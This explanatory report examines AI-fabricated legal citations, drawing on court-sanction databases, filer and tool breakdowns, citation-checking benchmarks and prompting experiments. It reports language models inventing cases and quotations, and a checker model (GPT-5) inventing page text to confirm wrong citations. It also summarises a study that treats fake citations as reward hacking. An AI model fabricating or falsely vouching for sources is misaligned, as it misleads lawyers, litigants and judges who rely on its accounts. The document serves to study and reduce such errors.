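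Later results are directly comparable with Stanford's rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw only if they count whole answers, define hallucination the same way and come from questions of similar difficulty. Among tests of general chatbots, Fan and colleagues' HalluHard comes closest because it reused many of the Stanford questions. The two models it tested with web search had rates close to Westlaw's, but HalluHard measured the share of individual claims that were hallucinated rather than the share of whole answers. Its results therefore don't show that the chatbots did about as badly as Westlaw's tool did in 2024.

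| Comparison | What it measured | Comparable with the Stanford rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, July 2025 | Average points for accuracy, sources and presentation | No. It gave partial credit and tested none of the same products |
| Schwarcz and colleagues, late 2024 | Hallucinations in work that students handed in | No. The students could remove errors first |
| Law librarians, February 2025 | Judgments on three answers per product | No. The sample is too small for a rate |
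| Afane and colleagues, 2026 | Correct yes-or-no answers about state statutes | No. It covers the same two brands, but different features and one narrow task |
| Drozdov and colleagues, 2026 | Answers that met every requirement | No. An omission counts as a failure, and all the models were general ones |
| Fan and colleagues, 2026 | False or unsupported claims | Partly. Most questions are the same, but the rate is per claim |

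## What do court filings show about errors in real use?

Court records show that invented and misused authorities regularly reach judges, in filings from both lawyers and people representing themselves. Some of the lawyers had used tools made for legal research. The records can't show how often AI makes such mistakes.

The best-known public record is *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. On 19 October 2026 it listed 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to Demir. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

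### What gets a case into the database

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not enough. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. He does not try to record every false citation or every use of AI in court.

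The evidence of AI use is thin in some entries. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, an Australian appeal from May 2023, the court found that a man without a lawyer had cited "fictitious" authorities, and said only that he might have had help, perhaps from a program such as ChatGPT. Another entry, from Manchester, relies on a report in the *Law Society Gazette*, and it is unclear whether the court issued a formal decision. A few entries have little to do with citations. A Brazilian lawyer, for example, was fined after sending an electoral court a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

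Each entry in Charlotin's database is a legal matter, which may contain many errors. *Mata v. Avianca* counts once, although Charlotin records ten instances of invented case law in it. Many entries did not lead to a punishment. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 587 American entries involving lawyers. Of these, 116 recorded a professional sanction, and in 158 the lawyer had to pay a penalty or the other side's fees, with a median of $3,000. The database also includes warnings and orders to explain a filing.

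### How fast the count has grown

The database held 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025), about 712 in late December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 1,455 by 17 May 2026.

Part of this growth comes from older decisions that Charlotin learned about later. By Demir's figures, 939 matters date from before 2026, over 200 more than the database contained at the end of 2025. The count for the most recent months is therefore probably also too low and will rise as more decisions turn up.

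Other counts have risen too. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) counted 367 cases in American federal courts in 2025 and more than 225 in the first quarter of 2026. TheNote's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds* (2026) summarises a study, without naming its authors, that found 25 American cases in early 2025 and 249 in the last quarter of that year. The count for the first quarter of 2026 was nearly as high. The rise may have been levelling off, but the newest quarter's count is also the most likely to be incomplete.

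### Who filed the errors, and where

The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases (68%) in the database when Vaquill downloaded it. The rest came from dozens of other countries. *Prevalence of AI hallucinations in the legal context* (Romanov, 2025) reports an earlier count of 123 cases in the United States, 17 in Australia, 13 in Canada and 9 in the United Kingdom. These numbers can't show in which countries people use AI more carefully, because courts differ in how many decisions they publish and some countries' decisions are easier for researchers to find.

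The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of British cases, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee writes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that he knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025 and had expected better technology to solve the problem by now. The table compares his provisional breakdown with the American entries in Charlotin's database.

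| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,492 | 100 |
| Self-represented litigants | 59% | 64% |
| Lawyers | 39% | 18% |
| Other, mixed or unclear | 1% | 18% |

The two columns are only roughly comparable. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and counts lawyers who represent themselves as self-represented. Nearly half of his entries also come from the Employment Tribunal (24%) and the First-tier Tribunal (21%), where many people appear without a lawyer.

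We can't tell from the entries whether self-represented litigants make these errors at a higher rate than lawyers. At least one side has no lawyer in about three-quarters of American state civil cases, so self-represented litigants would make up a large share of the entries even if they were no more careless. To compare the two groups, we would need to know how many AI-assisted documents each files. Courts may also treat them differently, for example by ignoring a false citation from a tenant but writing several pages about one from a law firm.

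The number of lawyers in the database has grown. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. In February 2026 a federal appeals court cited Charlotin's total of 239 such cases. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) described that number as surprisingly low. Vaquill's total eight months later was more than twice as high, though the two counts may use different definitions of a case involving a lawyer.

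Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reviewed 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were small or had only one lawyer (Stanford CIS, 2025). Small firms have fewer people to check a brief, but they are also very common, so this figure doesn't establish that their lawyers are more likely to file an invented case. Large firms make these mistakes too. UIC Law Library reports that a court in Cook County, Illinois, ordered a large firm to pay $49,500 and one of its attorneys $10,000 over a brief that misrepresented fourteen points of law.

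A few of the entries involve expert witnesses or prosecutors, and some of the errors are in judges' own orders.

### Which tools they used

Courts usually don't find out which tool produced an error. In 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database gives the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Only 117 name one:

| Tool | Entries that name it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | About 57 |
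| Products sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw and Lexis | Roughly 30 to 40 |
| Claude | 14 |
| Copilot | 6 |
| Gemini | 5 |
| Perplexity | 3 |

ChatGPT's lead may reflect how many people use it. The 30 to 40 entries for legal products show that paying for a specialised tool does not keep errors out of court. We can't tell from these counts whether legal products are safer than ChatGPT, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with each.

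The named tools may also be an unrepresentative sample. A lawyer facing a sanction has a reason to mention a respected legal product and omit a free chatbot. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected explanations from court records, in which lawyers blamed IT problems and family emergencies, among other things. Even an honest lawyer may not know the source of an error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the lawyer listed Casetext and vLex among her sources, and the court did not establish which of them, if either, had produced the mistakes.

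### Why the count is not a hallucination rate

Nobody knows how many court filings people prepared with AI, so we can't calculate an error rate. Comparing the 1,492 American entries with the roughly twenty million civil cases filed in state courts each year would be misleading, because most of those cases may have involved no AI, and an unknown number contain false citations that nobody noticed.

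The numerator is incomplete too. An invented case enters the database only if the person drafting the document misses it, the other side or the judge notices it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin hears of that decision. Each step removes some errors. Suppose that people produce 500 drafts containing an invented authority in each of two years, and that the only change in the second year is that courts and opponents get better at noticing them:

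| Stage | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an invented authority | 500 | 500 |
| Filed without correction (40%) | 200 | 200 |
| Noticed (50%, then 80%) | 100 | 160 |
| Discussed in a decision (50%) | 50 | 80 |
| Added to the database (80%) | 40 | 64 |

The database would record a 60% increase even though neither the tools nor the people using them had gotten worse. The percentages are hypothetical, but detection has improved since *Mata*. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and anyone can look up a citation for free in CourtListener. People are also using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. More use could raise the count even if each filing were less likely to contain an error.

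The losses at the third step are probably largest in American state courts. *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called its eleven opinions "likely just the tip of the iceberg", because most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw. Romanov adds that there is no data on unreported decisions or on what people say aloud in court. Charlotin told NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found.

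So the rise from hundreds of cases to thousands doesn't show whether newer models invent more or fewer authorities. To find that out, researchers have to give different models the same prompts, as Liu and colleagues did with eight versions of ChatGPT.

### Errors that get past people

The database is better evidence of which mistakes people fail to catch before filing. Invented cases are common, although they are the easiest mistakes to catch. In the study that TheNote summarises, more than half of the errors were nonexistent cases, citations or other authorities. Many people evidently file documents without looking up every case.

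The same study found that over 80% of the errors were in citations to case law and the rest were in citations to statutes and regulations. This fits the evidence that models invent cases more readily than statutes, but it is weak support for that claim. Briefs may cite more cases than statutes, and readers are less likely to notice a false citation to a statute.

Of Charlotin's matters, 933 (42%) involve a misused real authority, and some of these also contain invented cases. Opponents and judges are less likely to notice a misused case than an invented one, so misuse is probably more underreported. But lawyers misdescribed real cases long before chatbots existed, so some of the 933 may include a human misreading that the court attributed to AI.

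In *United States v. Farris*, the appeals court held that citing real authorities "does not absolve" the lawyer of responsibility for the false quotations in a brief he prepared with CoCounsel (LLRX). It also warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers" (quoted in Vaquill).

### What the tool did and what the user assumed

A false citation ends up in a filing when a tool produces it and a person decides to rely on it. Three matters from 2026 show why it helps to consider these two steps separately.

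In a Los Angeles lawsuit, *Meni-Siliga v. A's Contractor*, lawyers for the insurer State Farm filed several motions that cited nonexistent cases and included made-up quotations. One of the lawyers said she had used Irys, an AI platform for lawyers, and had failed to verify some of the citations, according to the AI Incident Database's *State Farm Defense Counsel Acknowledged AI-Assisted Filings in Meni-Siliga v. A's Contractor* (2026). She had believed Irys checked its citations against Westlaw (LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026)). The other side's lawyers found the errors, and her firm apologised.

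She believed that Irys ran such a check, but it probably ran no effective one, because a search of Westlaw should expose a case that doesn't exist. How much of the blame belongs to the company depends partly on whether Irys had led her to expect a check. Either way, she seems to have done less checking herself because she thought the product would do it.

The judge ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* points out that this is one cent below the $1,000 at which California law requires a notice to the State Bar. A count based on such notices would miss the case.

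The second matter, *Mercante v. Tarzia*, came before a federal court in New York in October 2026. The person who wrote the filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Demir presents this as the same failure that Magesh and colleagues measured in commercial research tools, but the admission doesn't establish that the tool was wrong. The tool may have misstated the law, or the writer may have left out a qualification from a correct answer. Determining which happened would require comparing the filings with the tool's original answers.

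In the third, which reached the High Court as judgment number 2778 of 2026, an English prosecutor cited an invented case that came from an AI answer in a web search. Search engines now often place a generated answer above the ordinary links, where a hurried reader can take it for a summary of a real page. Even a lawyer who avoids chatbots can therefore come across an invented case, which may come from the model itself or from a page that the search found.

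## Can invented authorities be prevented or caught automatically?

Software can catch most invented cases, including ones like the English prosecutor's, by looking them up in a database. It is much less reliable at detecting when a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for. Instructions and search tools can also reduce errors while a model is writing, but the effect varies widely between models.

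### Looking up the citation

The simplest check is to look up each citation in a case database and compare the case name there with the one in the document. Free Law Project's Citation Lookup page opens the case that a citation points to, at no charge. If someone pastes in a longer passage, it looks up only the first citation (Hicks).

Developers can check a whole brief with Free Law Project's API, a service that other programs can call. It accepts about fifty pages of text, finds the citations, matches valid ones to opinions and flags any that are invalid or ambiguous, according to the project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024). At launch in April 2024, the database held nearly ten million citations. The project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* now lists 18,119,492.

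Other citation checkers use the same database. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a test of one on a brief to which the reviewer had added made-up citations. The checker flagged the made-up citations, but it also flagged several real ones. Some of these had only a Westlaw number and got the same "not found" message as the made-up citations. Others had abbreviated party names, such as "U.S. Dep't of Justice", which the checker treated as mismatches.

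A lookup also can't detect a misquotation, a misstated holding or an overruled case. Free Law Project is building a free citator to identify overruled cases and testing it on a benchmark made with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. For misstated holdings, Hicks recommends "a careful read of the cited case".

### Agents that check citations

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to test whether language models can do more of this checking. It has 1,300 short excerpts: 1,000 come from federal appeal briefs, and 300 are statements of court holdings written by language models. The excerpts contain 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them false. They planted errors in half of the brief excerpts, for example by replacing one or two words of a quotation with synonyms.

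They tested the models on 390 of the excerpts. Each model could take up to 30 steps per excerpt to look up citations, search CourtListener and the web, and read opinions. For each excerpt, the model kept a list of the citations, quotations and claims, and marked each one as correct, false or still to be checked.

The results again use F1, which combines recall, here the share of the errors that a model found, with precision, the share of its flags that were right. GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% but an F1 of only 55.0%, and its precision follows from those two figures:

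precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

About six in ten of its flags were false alarms. The table shows what this would mean for a court clerk checking documents that contain 100 errors. The last system is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8 with its own search procedure and a different prompt.

| System | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms |
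|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no tools | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| GPT-5, with tools | 84 | 16 | 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with tools | 67 | 33 | 329 |
| Claude Code, with tools | 63 | 37 | 20 |

At the benchmark's error rate, 100 errors would come with about 300 correct citations. With GPT-5, the clerk would have to check about 200 flagged items and would miss 16 errors. With Claude Code, the clerk would have to check only about 80 flagged items but would miss more than a third of the errors.

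Real briefs probably contain a smaller share of errors than the benchmark, which would make the flags less useful. If 5% of citations were false and GPT-5 still wrongly flagged about 40 of every 100 correct ones, as it did in the benchmark, only about one flag in ten would be right.

Recall also depended on the kind of error:

| Kind of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
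| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

Claude Code hardly ever caught a wrong page number. It raised few false alarms, but that may be partly because it rarely flagged page numbers.

Many of the false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test excerpts included 132 real citations that CourtListener could not match. Gemini flagged 65.9% of these as false and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed another 40 by other means, such as finding a later opinion that cited the same case.

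The checking also takes a lot of computing. GPT-5 used an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although the typical excerpt had only two citations. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, and running out of steps accounted for more than a third of its misses. In about 40% of excerpts, it wasted steps repeating an identical citation lookup. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations, so checking it at this rate would take thousands of steps.

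Even so, the agent found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made before ChatGPT existed, such as "216 F.3d 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659". A lawyer checking a draft may not mind a few false alarms if the software also catches such mistakes.

### Does the cited page support the claim?

Scores for page numbers in LePhantomCite are low partly because some free copies of opinions lack them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) avoided this problem by giving models the text of the cited page. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Verma changed the case in some citations and only the page number in others, then asked the models whether the cited text supported the claim.

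The fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the substitutions when the new case came from an unrelated document. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Missing page numbers therefore explain only part of the problem.

In one example, a court opinion quotes an earlier decision as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrongly stated that the page "explicitly says" something similar. It invented supporting text like this for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, so a checker's explanation can be as misleading as the brief itself.

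Verma then tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation merely because the topic matched. These are some of the results for court opinions:

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Correct citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Correct citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
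| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.5% | 43.7% | 82.6% | 64.2% |

The stricter prompt made every model flag more correct citations as well as more wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini caught more wrong pages than the other three models, but it also flagged nearly two-thirds of the correct citations. The tradeoff was much better for Claude Opus 4.6, whose detection rate rose 15 points while its false-alarm rate rose one point.

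Ordinary software could do part of this checking. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 failed to notice that a quotation was cited to the wrong page, the quoted words did not appear on that page. A simple text search would have caught most of these errors, although it might mishandle quotations that contain brackets or ellipses.

A wrong page number is also less serious than a wrong case, because the decision may support the claim a few pages earlier. Demir and Canbaz tested a more important check, whether the opinion as a whole supports a claim. For 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, they had a language model write short descriptions like the ones lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. Some descriptions were accurate, some contradicted the opinion, and some added a detail it did not contain. Seven models then checked the descriptions against the full text.

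The models were better at spotting contradictions than added details. They accepted only 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims with added details. The hardest of these named a relevant precedent that the opinion never mentions, and the models classified only 72% of them correctly on average. Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly half of the claims with added details, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview accepted 3.7%. Gemini's score may overstate its accuracy, because Demir and Canbaz used the same model to collect the sample descriptions and apparently also to write the test claims.

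Some of the errors are debatable. In one description, an appeal involved leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The opinion gives only the number of the traffic law that makes this a crime, so the description counts as unsupported under the benchmark, although a lawyer would probably accept it.

All seven models misjudged only 8 of the 3,396 claims, so having several models check each other may help. In Demir's experiment with legal holdings, the software accepted an answer only if two models agreed, which cut wrong citations by about half.

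The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2026, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

### Telling the model not to guess

Preventing false citations would be better than searching for them afterwards, and the simplest way to try is to give the model an instruction. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* measured the effect by adding different endings to the same questions. It tested twelve versions of open models, with 8 to 70 billion weights, on 900 questions, including 300 about American federal case law. A third of the questions were about something that did not exist.

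| Added to the question | Legal answers with a fabricated citation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9% |
| A request for a thorough answer of several paragraphs | 22.2% |
| A request for at least two academic citations | 53.7% |
| An instruction to admit uncertainty instead of guessing | 7.7% |

Asking for citations tripled the share of legal answers that contained a fabricated citation, while asking for a long answer raised it only slightly. The increase may be smaller for a lawyer who asks for cases, because the test prompt asked for "academic" citations, with authors and a journal, which don't suit a question about case law. The rates for finished chatbots are probably higher than those in the table, because three of the twelve versions tested had not yet had chat training and rarely cited anything.

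Telling the models to admit uncertainty more than halved the fabrication rate, mostly because they cited less. Across all subjects, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. Among the answers that still cited something, the share with a fabricated citation fell only from about 49% to 35%, so users still can't trust the citations that remain.

The instruction also helped some of the twelve versions far more than others, and the experiment did not include any commercial models.

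### Supplying the law, or making the model search

A user can also paste the relevant law into the prompt. In the Japanese bar exam test by Choi and colleagues, adding the text of statutes helped Claude 3 Opus a great deal but GPT-4o very little. The user must also know which law is relevant, which is often what they are trying to find out. Demir and Canbaz's results show that a model may not stick to the text even when it is provided.

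When a model can search, the user does not have to find the law. On legal questions, Fan and colleagues found that search reduced false claims for Claude Opus 4.5 but made no clear difference for GPT-5.2. Search had a much larger effect on whether sources existed, at least for questions about scientific papers, where Claude's wrong references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. Even with search, 29.5% of Claude's claims on those questions had content that the source did not support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that systems with search invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

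Fan and colleagues left the search tools on their default settings, so the models could presumably still answer without searching. Apparently no one has measured how often a model invents American cases when the software forces it to search for every citation.

A stricter system could delete any citation that fails a lookup. It would stop nearly all invented cases, but it would also delete real ones missing from the database. CourtListener, for example, could not match a tenth of the citations in the old briefs that Liu and colleagues studied. The system also would not catch real cases that the model misdescribed.

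### Who can afford to check?

American court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has them all. PACER, the federal courts' own system, charges by the page, and commercial databases charge up to $100 per search. The page numbers lawyers must cite often come from commercial publishers' editions. Liu and colleagues argue that better models alone won't solve this, because an agent can't check pages it can't access.

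A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can settle most false alarms in a minute or two, but a tenant without one may see only that a case was "not found" and be unable to tell whether the chatbot invented it or the free database lacks it. This problem may become more common because newer models cite less famous cases, which free databases are more likely to lack. Liu and colleagues warn that people without lawyers may give up on AI altogether if courts raise penalties without improving access.

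Failing to check the other side's citations can also cost lawyers money. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, the court penalised a lawyer for fabricated authorities but refused to make him pay the opposing lawyers, who had not alerted the court to them. Verma suggests that courts may come to expect lawyers to check their opponents' filings as well as their own.

Access is better in Canada, where CanLII, a non-profit database run by the country's law societies, has nearly all court decisions since 2001 and is free. An Ontario tribunal wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Romanov's early count still included 13 Canadian matters with AI errors, so some people evidently file without searching.
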